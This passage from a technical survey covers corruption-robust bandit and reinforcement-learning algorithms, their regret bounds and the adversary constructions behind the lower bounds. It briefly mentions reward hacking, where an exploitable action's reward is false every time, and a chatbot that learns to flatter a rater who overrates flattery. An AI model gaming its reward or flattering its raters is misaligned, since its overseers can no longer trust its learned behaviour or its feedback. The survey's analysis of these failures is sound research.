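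For n actions, the regret is about √(dT·log n) + dC. The theorem establishes how regret grows with d, T and C, but Di and Gu also state its constants, which are large enough that the bound guarantees almost nothing at the following scale. With 11 actions, d = 10, a million rounds and a 1 percent chance of failure, the bound is about 1.8 million even without corruption. Rewards in their setting range from −1 to 1, so the most a learner can lose is 2 million. Each unit of corruption adds about 1,100, so the bound reaches that maximum at a C of about 180.

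In each round, CRW-FTRL solves an optimisation problem whose size depends on the number of actions, so the computation is manageable when there are few actions. Di and Gu achieve the rate d√T + dC on a general action set by replacing the set with a fine grid, which under their formula can have up to about 10^63 points for d = 10 and a million rounds. It is an open question whether a computationally efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

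### Upper and lower bounds by measure

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "Fixed" and "changing" refer to the reward vector.

| Problem | Total | Upper bound | Lower bound | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K separate actions | C∞ | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + C∞ | EXP3, for corruption fixed in advance |
| K separate actions | C | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) + KC | SE-WR with a stopping rule |
| Linear, fixed | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Randomised phased elimination |
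| Linear, fixed | C | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | Randomised phased elimination, uncertainty weighting |
| Linear, changing | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Another "regularised leader" method, by Liu and colleagues |
| Linear, changing | C | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | CRW-FTRL |

The upper and lower bounds in every row match up to logarithmic and constant factors, so when the corruption budget is known, only those factors and the computing time can still be improved for these problems.

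### Continuous action spaces

The term KC grows with the number of actions, which is infinite for a learner that sets a price or tunes a machine. If rewards are not linear, the learner needs another assumption about how the rewards of different actions are related. In a Lipschitz bandit, actions are points in a space, and the mean rewards of two actions differ by at most the distance between them. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) studies this setting under both weak and strong corruption.

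They measure the size of the problem by its zooming dimension z. The number of balls of radius about r needed to cover all actions with a gap of at most r grows like r^(−z). Only near-optimal actions count, so z can be smaller than the dimension of the space. For a smooth, rounded peak in four dimensions, z is 2. Under strong corruption, every algorithm has regret of at least order

C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1))

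on some problem, even if it knows C. For z = 2, C = 1,000 and a million rounds, this is 10 × 10,000 = 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the term KC with ten actions. Sampling error alone contributes about T^(3/4), or 31,600.

The proof uses a reward function with one small peak that the adversary can hide. Divide a unit square of actions into a grid of 100 squares with sides of 0.1. The mean reward is zero everywhere except in one square, where it rises to 0.05 at the centre. Whenever the learner plays an action in that square, the adversary lowers the reward to zero. Each play uses at most 0.05 of the corruption budget, so a budget of 1,000 hides the peak for at least 20,000 plays. In a million rounds, the learner can play at most 50 of the squares 20,000 times each. If the peak lies in one of the others, the learner only ever sees rewards of zero. It then spends at least 980,000 rounds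 outside the peak's square and loses 0.05 in each, for a total loss of at least 49,000. The same kind of argument for ten separate actions gave a loss of 4,000.

The formula is the KC bound with the number of squares in place of K. A finer grid gives the adversary more places to hide the peak, but the peak must be lower because rewards can change only gradually with distance. The grid of 100 squares balances these two effects for C = 1,000. With C = 100,000, the formula gives about 464,000, less than the million for ten separate actions, and the worst case there is a grid of only four or five squares.

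Kang and colleagues match this lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, by adding C/N to the confidence radii of the existing zooming algorithm. That algorithm tries a new action only when the confidence balls around previously tried actions leave part of the space uncovered, so it samples most densely where rewards look high. In simulations on a one-dimensional problem with 50,000 rounds, a strong attack with a budget of 3,000 raised the unmodified algorithm's regret from 367 to 10,884. For weak corruption, they prove only that a loss of order C∞ is unavoidable, and they leave open whether an algorithm can confine the effect of corruption to a separate term that does not grow with T.

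## What is lost when the total corruption is unknown

The total corruption is rarely known. If a learner is designed for too small a corruption budget, its regret guarantee no longer holds. If the budget is too large, the learner plays bad actions for many rounds, even when no rewards are corrupted. Under weak corruption, a randomising learner can avoid both problems with little extra regret. Under strong corruption, no learner can avoid both, and the most corruption a learner can withstand is roughly equal to its regret on uncorrupted rewards.

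### Weak corruption

EXP3 does not need to know C∞, but its regret bound is of order √T even when all rewards are honest and the gaps are large. Successive Elimination achieves regret of order log T in that case. Lykouris and colleagues wanted regret that is logarithmic when rewards are honest and grows gradually with corruption.

Their learner has about log₂ T of the parallel copies described earlier, one for each power of two that the budget might be. Copy ℓ acts with probability 2^(−ℓ). If C∞ is 1,000, copy 10 receives a total corruption of only about 1 on average, and slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to protect it. The adversary may still mislead the faster copies, so when a copy drops an action, all faster copies drop it too. If this leaves a fast copy with no actions, the learner plays one that survives in a slower copy.

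The slow copies take a long time to drop an inferior action. Copy 10 needs about log T/Δ² plays to do so, and in the meantime the faster copies may play that action in most rounds. The resulting regret is of order K·C∞/Δ for each inferior action. With ten actions, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, and C∞ = 1,000, the total is 900,000 even without logarithmic factors, whereas the most a learner could lose in a million rounds is 100,000.

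Gupta and colleagues reduced the corruption term to K·C∞, or 10,000 in this example. Their algorithm, BARBAR (short for "bad arms get recourse"), works in phases. In each phase it plays every action about λ/g² times, where g is the action's gap as estimated from the previous phase alone and λ is a constant that sets the confidence level. Actions that look bad get few plays, but the algorithm never drops them for good.

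The additive bound follows from the dilution described earlier. If the corruption in a phase of N rounds totals C_m, the error in every action's average is at most about C_m/N. In the next phase, an inferior action that benefits from this error adds regret of about C_m/N per play. The algorithm plays it at most 4N times, so each action adds regret of order C_m, and K actions add K·C_m. The error also affects later phases, but its influence on the estimated gaps shrinks eightfold with each phase while the maximum number of plays only quadruples. The added regret therefore halves with each later phase, and the sum over all phases is of order K·C∞.

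Gupta and colleagues give an example in which their algorithm actually loses this much. Without corruption, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The adversary sets the good action's reward to 0 throughout one phase of C∞ rounds. All actions then look alike, so the learner plays each of them about C∞ times in the next phase. The constants are also large. With ten actions, a million rounds and a 1 percent chance of failure, λ is about 12,300, and the first phase alone takes about 123,000 rounds.

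A learner that can revise its plan only a few times is more vulnerable to this kind of attack. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) considers an adversary that sets all rewards to zero until the end of a batch, so the learner has to play the whole next batch without knowing which actions are better. If that batch is nine times as long as all earlier batches combined, a corruption of 1,000 causes regret on the order of 9,000.

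Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, analyse a simpler method called SAMBA. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts its action probabilities directly instead of estimating rewards. When SAMBA draws an action other than its current favourite, it raises that action's probability in proportion to the reward. When the favourite earns a reward, it lowers the probabilities of all the others. The probabilities are all it stores, so a false reward affects it only once, and honest rewards undo the effect in a number of rounds proportional to the size of the corruption. If Δ is the smallest gap, the regret is of order

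K·log T/Δ + C∞/Δ.

SAMBA doesn't need to know C∞, but it does need a lower bound on the smallest gap, because its step size must be below Δ/(μ* − Δ). Liu, Wang and Fang call its regret bound asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap is treated as a constant. For a gap of 0.1 and C∞ = 1,000, SAMBA's corruption term is 10,000, the same as BARBAR's with ten actions. Their comparison of algorithms also lists "regularised leader" methods with regret of order K·log T/Δ + C∞. These methods need to know neither C∞ nor the smallest gap, but they solve an optimisation problem in every round. In this setting, therefore, not knowing the total corruption doesn't worsen regret's order of growth.

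Linear contextual bandits behave similarly. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), a learner that does not know C∞ can achieve regret of d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞, up to logarithmic factors, if the sets of available actions are independent random draws or come from a suitable Markov chain.

Not knowing the total corruption increases regret in some problems, even for learners that randomise. In *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026), a seller chooses a price in each round without knowing what the buyer would pay. If buyers value the item at 1/2, every higher price loses the sale. But only higher prices could reveal that the true value is 1 and that corruption is making it look like 1/2. A seller with very low regret in the uncorrupted case tries those prices too rarely to find out. No seller can therefore guarantee regret of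 order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T for every C.

### Strong corruption defeats a learner with low clean regret

Under strong corruption, a similar comparison of two worlds gives a much worse result. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if a learner guarantees regret of at most R on uncorrupted rewards (its clean regret), and R is at most T/16, then an adversary with a budget of 2R can make the learner's regret linear in T.

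Their proof uses two actions without noise.

| | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| World B | 1/4 | 3/8 |

World A has no corruption. Action 2 is the worse action, and each play of it adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner with regret at most R plays it at most 8R times.

In world B, action 2 is better. Whenever the learner plays it, the adversary lowers the reward from 3/8 to 1/8, which uses 1/4 unit of corruption. A budget of 2R allows 8R such changes.

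As long as the budget lasts, the learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way. It therefore plays action 2 at most 8R times in world B too, and the budget never runs out. It plays action 1 in at least T − 8R rounds, which is at least half of them, and loses 1/8 each time, so its regret is at least T/16.

If the clean guarantee holds only with some probability, the conclusion holds with the same probability. (Bogunovic and colleagues write the two worlds as linear bandits with different action vectors, which a learner could tell apart. Keeping the vectors fixed and changing the unknown reward vector gives the same rewards and closes this gap.)

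Over a million rounds, a learner with a clean regret of 1,000 plays action 2 at most 8,000 times. The adversary needs a budget of 2,000, and the learner loses at least 124,000. The same budget does more damage when the worlds differ more. If action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and action 2 gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B, an adversary with a budget of 2,000 can make the learner lose at least 499,000.

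A weak adversary would need a budget of 250,000 to make world B look like world A, because it has to lower action 2's reward by 1/4 in every round.

Knowing the budget protects the learner because it then accepts higher regret in world A. Given C = 2,000, SE-WR drops action 2 in world A only after more than 32,000 plays, four times as many as the adversary can corrupt in world B. It therefore loses at least 4,000 in world A, even though there is no corruption there to guard against.

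A learner can find out that it was wrong about an action only by trying it again, and when rewards are uncorrupted, most of these retests are wasted. A learner that does very well on uncorrupted rewards therefore rarely retests the actions it has rejected, so an attacker needs little corruption to keep it wrong about them. The low-corruption attacks described earlier, on learners with logarithmic clean regret, fit this pattern. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack on UCB that needs total corruption of only about √(log T).

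### The trade-off between clean regret and robustness

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a condition on regret bounds of the form T^α + C^β, where α is at least 1/2 and below 1. Without corruption, such a learner has regret of order T^α, so a budget of order T^α is enough to make its regret linear. At that budget the bound is of order T^α + T^(αβ). This can be as large as T only if αβ is at least 1, so

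β ≥ 1/α.

For a bound of the form T^α·C^β, the same steps give β ≥ 1/α − 1.

The table compares the smallest bounds that satisfy the first condition with the rate for a known budget, for two values of α over a million rounds. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions.

| Total corruption | Known budget: √T + C | α = 1/2: √T + C² | α = 2/3: T^(2/3) + C^(3/2) |
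|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 10,032 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 | 41,623 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | vacuous | 1,010,000 |

With α = 1/2, the guarantee fails near C = 1,000. With α = 2/3, it holds until about C = 10,000, but the learner's regret is of order 10,000 even without corruption. In both cases, the guarantee fails when the corruption reaches the regret the learner would have without it.

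### Guessing the budget

PE-WR, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, works in phases that double in length. It starts with an assumed corruption budget of √T/K and later halves it from phase to phase. At the end of each phase, it eliminates actions by SE-WR's rule, using only that phase's rewards and the current assumed budget.

With ten actions and a million rounds, the guesses are 100 for the first twelve phases, then 64, 32, 16 and so on. An adversary with a budget of 50 cannot get the best action eliminated until the phase with a guess of 32, which starts after about 82,000 rounds. In that phase the learner plays each remaining action at least 8,192 times, so the adversary can shift an average by at most 50/8,192, or about 0.006. The best action can then be eliminated only in favor of one whose true mean is within about 0.012 of its own. Over the remaining rounds, this mistake adds at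 most about 10,000 to the regret.

In general, the guess falls below C when phases are about T/C rounds long. A corruption of C can then shift the averages by about KC/(T/C) = KC²/T. If the learner loses this much in each of T rounds, the total is KC², and the full bound is

√(KT) + KC².

PE-WR refines a method that Bogunovic and colleagues designed for linear bandits, where the corruption also adds a term of order C². They tested a version with smaller constants on 50 actions in five dimensions over 40,000 rounds, with a corruption budget of 150. Some attacks began only after the algorithm's guess fell below the true budget. The robust algorithm's average regret was similar to that of Thompson sampling and LinUCB, the version of UCB for linear bandits. In the worst two of ten runs, however, the regret of those two kept growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's levelled off.

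MS-SE-WR, also by Wang and colleagues, runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR with a stopping rule, each assuming a different corruption budget (2, 4, 8 and so on). In an approach called model selection, a "master" algorithm treats the copies as the actions of another bandit problem, picking one in each round and learning which does best. Depending on the master, the expected regret is bounded by KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For ten actions and a million rounds, these bounds become vacuous at C = 100 and C = 1,000, respectively. The proof is also less secure than the one for PE-WR. It relies on a general theorem about model selection and does not separately examine whether a strong adversary could mislead the master, which picks copies at random and learns from corrupted rewards.

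Judged by their bounds, neither adaptive method is better than fixing one guess of the total corruption. If SE-WR with a stopping rule uses a guess of √(T/K), which is 316 in this example, its regret is of order √(KT) + 316K, or about 6,300, for any corruption up to 316. PE-WR's bound is already about 103,000 at C = 100 and becomes vacuous at C = 316. A fixed guess of 1,000 gives about 13,200 for any corruption up to 1,000, whereas the √(KC)·T^(2/3) bound is about 31,600 at C = 1 and reaches a million at C = 1,000. The adaptive methods may degrade more gradually when the corruption exceeds the guess, but their bounds don't establish this.

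By deciding how much regret to accept when there is no corruption, the designer of a learner in effect decides how much strong corruption it can withstand. Recent algorithms leave this decision to the user. Di and Gu's method requires the total corruption C as an input, as does the main algorithm in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026), which covers rewards, such as clicks, whose expected value is a nonlinear function of a linear score.

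### Retests that cost nothing

The theorem depends on the learner being able to avoid an action and so learn nothing about it. This cannot happen in the linear contextual bandit that Bogunovic and colleagues study, because random perturbations change the vectors of the available actions in every round. Whatever the learner chooses, the vectors it plays point in many directions, so it learns something about every action.

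In this setting, a greedy learner that always plays the action with the highest estimated reward, with no deliberate exploration and no knowledge of C, has regret of order

(√(dT) + C)/λ₀

up to logarithms, even under strong corruption. Here λ₀ measures how diverse the perturbed vectors are. With little diversity λ₀ is close to zero and the bound is useless. For normally distributed perturbations with a small standard deviation η, λ₀ is roughly proportional to η².

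Bogunovic and colleagues ran simulations with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 50. Under an attack that reversed the sign of the rewards, the greedy learner's regret was still rising linearly at the end without perturbations, but was nearly flat with large ones. They also tested learners on film ratings, offering 30 films picked at random from 1,682 in each of 20,000 rounds, with a corruption budget of 150. The greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks, although Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still cause linear regret.

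## Corruption in reinforcement learning over many steps

A bandit learner can try any action in any round, but a learner in an MDP has to reach a state before it can learn about it, and its estimates for one state depend on its estimates for the states that follow. This gives an adversary more ways to do damage. It can falsify transitions as well as rewards, so that the learner is also wrong about where its actions lead. A few false observations at the entrance to a region can also keep the learner out of it entirely.

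### How a false observation spreads

Many of these algorithms build on value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of an episode. The estimated value of an action is its average reward plus the average estimated value of the states that came next. Suppose a late state offers a single action, and corruption has made its average reward 0.4 too low. An earlier action that leads there with probability p then looks 0.4p worse than it is. If the moves are deterministic, all of the error carries back to the first step. The learner may then choose a different first action and stop collecting data on every state beyond the one it rejected, including states with uncorrupted rewards.

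False transitions spread error in the same way. After the learner has tried an action N times in a state, one false transition shifts the estimated transition probabilities by 1/N. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the values of two possible next states can differ by up to H, the number of steps in an episode, so the estimated value of the action shifts by up to H/N.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, use this to protect a learner that knows an upper limit C on the number of corrupted episodes. One corrupted episode can contain up to H false observations of the same state and action, so C episodes shift an estimate by at most H²C/N. This is the allowance C/N from the bandit algorithm SE-WR, multiplied by H². The learner adds it to the bonus in UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which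 is value iteration with optimistic estimates. As N grows, the allowances for one state and action add up to about H²C·log T. With S states and A actions, the regret is of order

√(SAT) + S²A + SAC,

up to logarithms and powers of H. The term SAC corresponds to KC in a bandit with K actions.

### Exploration when C is unknown

The first bandit method that worked without knowing C used elimination. It does not carry over directly to MDPs, where elimination can fail even on uncorrupted data. Lykouris and colleagues prove this for learners that choose at random among the actions they have not yet ruled out. They use a combination lock, which gives a reward only after H correct choices in a row. Until the learner first opens the lock, its data look the same as data from an environment with no rewards. All actions are equally good in that environment, so a sound elimination rule has to keep them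 all. The learner therefore keeps choosing at random and opens the lock with probability A^(−H) per episode. For any number of episodes T up to A^H/4, its expected regret is at least T/8. With two actions and 20 steps, its expected regret is at least 32,768 over the first 262,144 episodes.

UCBVI opens the lock much faster because it seeks out what it has not tried, but early corruption easily misleads optimistic algorithms like it. Lykouris and colleagues therefore keep the parallel copies of the earlier bandit algorithm, in which slower copies rule out actions for faster ones, but have each copy run UCBVI on the actions that remain.

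In an MDP, however, a misled fast copy may visit states that the slow copies never reach, leaving them no data to correct it with. The learner solves this by switching copies during an episode. At each step, with a small probability of order 1/H, a slower copy takes over and finishes the episode, so the slower copies also gather data in the states the faster ones visit.

The adversary in this model sees all earlier episodes and the learner's randomised policy for the current one, but not the random draws. It corrupts C episodes, in which it may replace the rewards and transitions entirely. In terms of T and C alone, the regret bound is of order (1 + C)√T + C². *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduces this to √T + C², but the computing time of its algorithm grows with the number of policies, and so exponentially with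 the number of states. Both bounds are vacuous once C reaches √T.

### Choosing between assumed budgets

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieved a regret bound of √T + C for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, using an algorithm that doesn't need to know C. With T = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 100, this bound is about 1,100, compared with about 111,000 and 11,000 for the previous two, ignoring factors other than T and C.

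Their adversary sees only past episodes. They measure corruption through the Bellman operator, the formula that adds an action's reward to the expected value of the next state. Lowering a reward by 0.1 changes the result by 0.1, and so does moving a probability of 0.1 from a next state worth 1 to one worth 0. The corruption in an episode is H times the largest such change over all states and actions, whether or not the learner visits that state and takes that action. C is the sum of these amounts over all episodes, so it is a total for weak corruption, like C∞.

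The algorithm, COBE, uses model selection, as MS-SE-WR does for bandits, to choose among copies of an algorithm such as the widened UCBVI. Each copy is set up for a different assumed total of corruption. Suppose T is a million and the smallest assumed total is about √T, say 1,024. The copies then have assumed totals of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, and COBE picks them with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The copy with an assumed total of 4,096 acts in an eighth of the episodes and so receives about an eighth of the corruption, which means it has to allow for only about 512. Every other copy also has to allow for only about 512, so the copies with larger assumed totals have little more regret than those with smaller ones.

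COBE also compares the copies' total rewards, dividing each total by the probability of picking that copy. If a copy that assumes less corruption falls behind one that assumes more, by a wider margin than noise and their regret bounds allow, the true corruption must exceed the smallest amount assumed. COBE then drops the copy that assumes the least corruption and restarts with twice that amount as the smallest assumption. Until then, the test prevents any copy from falling far behind one whose assumption is correct.

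This result is compatible with the theorem, which also covers MDPs, that a learner with low clean regret suffers linear regret under strong corruption. Wei and colleagues count the corruption of the better action in every round, including rounds in which the learner does not choose that action. In the earlier example with a million rounds, a budget of 2,000 caused a loss of at least 124,000. If C were 2,000, a bound of √T + C would allow a loss of only about 3,000, but by their count C is 250,000, which puts the bound far above the actual loss.

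The proof also shows where strong corruption would break COBE, which relies on each copy receiving only its share of the corruption. A strong adversary can often tell from the action which copy is acting, and with a budget of 1,000 it could direct all of it at the copy that allows for only 512. Wei and colleagues note that a term of order C² is unavoidable against the strong adversary that Bogunovic and colleagues consider.

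This way of counting corruption makes the bound less useful when the reward has a permanent flaw. A single state whose reward is always overstated adds to C in every episode, even if the learner never visits it, so C grows in proportion to T.

### Strong corruption in large state spaces

In *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) measure corruption only at the states and actions the learner visits. The adversary acts after seeing the current state and action. C, which the learner has to know, is the sum of the changes to the Bellman operator at those pairs.

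Ye, Xiong and colleagues also drop the restriction to small state spaces. The learner picks its value estimates from a class of functions and, as in linear bandits, gives less weight to uncertain observations. A new observation is uncertain if functions that fit the earlier data about equally well disagree about it. In a linear class, dividing a function by a number gives another function in the class, so the usual proof still works with the weights. A general class lacks this property, so they group observations with similar weights, and the weights nearly cancel within each group.

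The regret is of order √(TH·D·log N) + D·C. Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class and the bonuses that the algorithm adds. D is the eluder dimension, summed over the H steps. For one step, this is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the earlier pairs never settle the value of the next one. In a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the bound becomes

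√(TH²d³) + HdC.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10, H = 10 and a million episodes that each have a total reward of at most 1, the first term is about 316,000 and each unit of corruption adds 100. The bound becomes vacuous when C reaches about 6,800, because it then equals the maximum possible regret of one million.

If the learner has to guess C, this bound holds with the guess in place of C, as long as the guess is high enough. If the guess is too low, regret can be linear, as the theorem for bandits would suggest. Under weak corruption, combining the algorithm with COBE makes up for not knowing C and gives regret of order √T + C.

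Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, study a learner that knows the rewards, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the resulting model. The adversary can therefore corrupt only the transitions. It sees the current state and action and then changes the distribution of the next state, but it cannot make an impossible transition possible. The size of a change is the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. Raising a probability from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts as 1, while lowering one from 50 to 25 percent counts as only 0.5, although it moves far more probability. The regret is again of order √T + C, and Ye, He and colleagues prove that a loss of order HdC is unavoidable in linear MDPs.

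| Work | What the adversary sees | What C adds up | Learner knows C | Regret in T and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Past episodes, current randomised policy | Corrupted episodes | No | (1 + C)√T + C² |
| Wei and colleagues | Past episodes | Largest change at any state and action | No | √T + C |
| Ye, Xiong and colleagues | Also the current state and action | Changes at visited states and actions | Yes | √T + C |
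| Ye, He and colleagues | Also the current state and action | Relative changes in next-state probabilities at visited pairs | Yes | √T + C |

### Why changing transitions are harder than changing rewards

If the transitions stay fixed, a learner can achieve regret of order √T on observed rewards even when an adversary picks new rewards for every episode. Each policy then visits a given state and action with the same probability in every episode, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities. The number of policies is exponential, but each observed reward gives information about every policy that passes through that state and action.

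When the transitions change as well, a policy's visiting probabilities change from one episode to the next, and this shared structure is gone. The combination lock is an example. With fixed transitions, a learner can solve the lock one step at a time, because it sees which action leads onwards and which leads to a dead end. Suppose instead that each step has two states, one on the path to the reward and one a dead end, and that the adversary swaps their roles at random in every episode. The correct sequence of actions still earns the reward every time, but the states the learner sees look random, and only the final reward shows whether all its choices were right. With two actions and 20 steps, it has to treat about a million sequences as separate actions in a bandit.

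*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) reviews the known result that regret must grow exponentially with the horizon H when the learner sees only what happens along its own path. It also cites a bound by Jin and colleagues on regret measured in the corrupted environment, which is √T plus the corruption of the transitions alone. Corruption of the rewards adds a term only when regret is measured in the uncorrupted environment.

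A corruption budget avoids the exponential growth by limiting how much the transitions change in total, but it is useless if one state is corrupted in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead limit where the changes can happen. The adversary controls the transitions at Λ steps of each episode, without any limit on their size, and the other steps follow fixed probabilities. The learner keeps a record of what happened at the adversarial steps: the state, the action and the next state. Given that record, the probability of reaching any later state no longer depends on the adversary, so the learner can work with stable quantities again. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret is of order

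H·√(T·(SA)^(Λ+1)).

With 10 states, two actions, 20 steps, two adversarial steps and a million episodes, this bound is about 1.8 million out of a possible 20 million. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, the regret grows like T^(2/3). But the guarantee assumes that observed rewards are real, so it does not cover false ones.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) assumes that transitions are fixed but unknown and that only rewards can be corrupted. The learner directly adjusts its action probabilities in each state. The corruption may depend on past episodes but not on the learner's current random choices, and C is the sum of the largest changes at each step. The learner does not need to know C, and its regret is of order U + √(UC), where U grows with T only as log²T if the gaps are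 fixed.

Li and colleagues count regret on observed rewards, so their bound is not directly comparable to U + C, even though it looks better. If U is 10,000 and C is 1,000, their bound is about 13,200, and the true regret can be higher by 2C, or 2,000. The same algorithm also handles arbitrary reward sequences, with lower regret when the rewards change little over time. Some regret from learning the transitions remains even if the rewards never change.

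### A constant share of false rewards

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, replace the budget with a constant probability ε that each reward is false, independently of everything else. A false reward can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the history, state and action. Their version of Q-learning drops the most extreme rewards before averaging and rejects averages outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the largest error in its value estimates is of order 1/√T + √ε.

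More data cannot remove the second term, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε. This is because they assume only that the honest rewards have bounded variance. If the standard deviation is σ, a share ε of honest rewards could lie about σ/√ε from the rest, moving the mean by ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε. The learner cannot tell whether such outliers are honest or corrupted. With 1 percent of rewards corrupted, the mean can be off by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

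Two of their assumptions exclude reward hacking. First, the data come from a fixed policy that tries every action in every state, so the learner's estimates never influence which data it gets next. Second, corruption is random, so most rewards for any given action are correct. In reward hacking, the reward for an exploitable action can be false every time, and dropping outliers does not help when all the observed rewards are wrong in the same way.

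### Flipped preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the learner's attempts, and the learner infers the reward from their choices instead of observing it as a number. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a regret bound for the case where an adversary flips some of these choices. In each of T episodes, a person compares the learner's trajectory (its sequence of states and actions) with a fixed reference trajectory. The adversary sees each choice before deciding whether to flip it. It can flip at most C choices in total, and the learner knows C.

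The learner gives less weight to comparisons in directions it has rarely explored, and it fixes each weight before the label arrives. Its goal is a good average over the worst share α of trajectories, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. For known transitions, the main terms of the regret are

(d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features. κ is the smallest rate at which the probability of preferring a trajectory rises with its reward. It is small when some comparisons are nearly certain, because such labels reveal little about the size of the difference. Focusing on the worst tenth of trajectories multiplies the corruption term by ten but the sampling term by only about three, because the false labels may all concern the trajectories in that tenth. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted learner consistently had lower regret than the same method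 without weights.

A limit on the number of flips describes an attacker with limited access better than it describes persistent bias among labelers. If bias flips 1 percent of the labels, C is T/100. With d = 10, κ = 0.1 and α = 1 (the ordinary average), the corruption term is then one unit of reward per episode, no matter how long the learner trains.

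## When the environment itself reacts to the policy

The bounds so far compare the learner with an alternative policy that would have faced the same true rewards. That is reasonable if the learner's behaviour affects the observed rewards but not the true ones. It can be wrong for a recommender system that changes what its users like, because a different recommender would have left them with different tastes.

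### Corrupted observations and changing rewards

Suppose a chatbot learns from the ratings of a person who overrates flattery, and overrates it more as they receive more of it. The corruption in the ratings depends on the whole history, but the true value of an honest answer does not depend on what the chatbot said before. Over T rounds, a fixed action would have earned T times its true mean reward, so ordinary regret on true reward is a sound measure however the corruption reacts.

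EXP3's guarantee for corruption fixed in advance also holds for weak corruption that reacts to the past, with C∞ replaced by its expected value. Observed regret must then compare the learner's rewards with the rewards each action would have produced given the learner's actual past.

Suppose the true reward also reacts to the learner's actions. In each round, every action pays 0 if the learner played action 2 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. A learner that always plays action 2 earns 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Its ordinary regret is zero, because action 1 would have paid the same in every round. But a learner that always played action 1 would have earned T. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use a similar case to point out that a learner can achieve low regret by lowering the rewards of the actions it is compared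 with.

Ordinary regret in an MDP accounts for the environment's reactions within an episode, since each policy's value depends on the states that policy would reach. It leaves out the effects of a policy that last into later episodes.

### Policy regret

Let r_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the reward in round t, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret against a fixed action a is the expected sum of

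r_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), a) − r_t(a_1, …, a_t).

The environment has reacted to the learner's actions, and a replaces only the latest one. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the learner secretly plays a while the environment responds to something else. Policy regret is instead the expected sum of

r_t(a, …, a) − r_t(a_1, …, a_t),

for the action a that makes this sum largest. It compares the learner with what a would have earned had the environment reacted to a from the start. If rewards depend only on the current action, the two definitions agree.

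No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. For a learner with K actions, let y be the action it is most likely to play first, which has a probability of at least 1/K. Every action gives a reward of 1 in the first round. After that, every action gives 0 if the first action was y and 1 if it was not. The learner therefore loses all later rewards with probability at least 1/K, whereas playing any action other than y throughout gives a total reward of T. The expected policy regret is thus at least (T − 1)/K, or about 500,000 for two actions and a million rounds. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions give the same reward in every round. The bound also holds if y is picked at random without knowledge of the learner, because the learner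 still starts with y with probability 1/K.

Their second example targets EXP3. The environment repeats EXP3's calculations on the history so far and sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 now gives it. When EXP3 plays an action with probability p, it observes a loss of p and divides it by p, so the estimated loss is exactly 1, and each action's estimated total loss is the number of times EXP3 has played it. EXP3 therefore favours the actions it has played least, and its probabilities stay close to 1/K. The expected loss in each round is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/K. With two actions and a million rounds, the expected total loss is at least 500,000.

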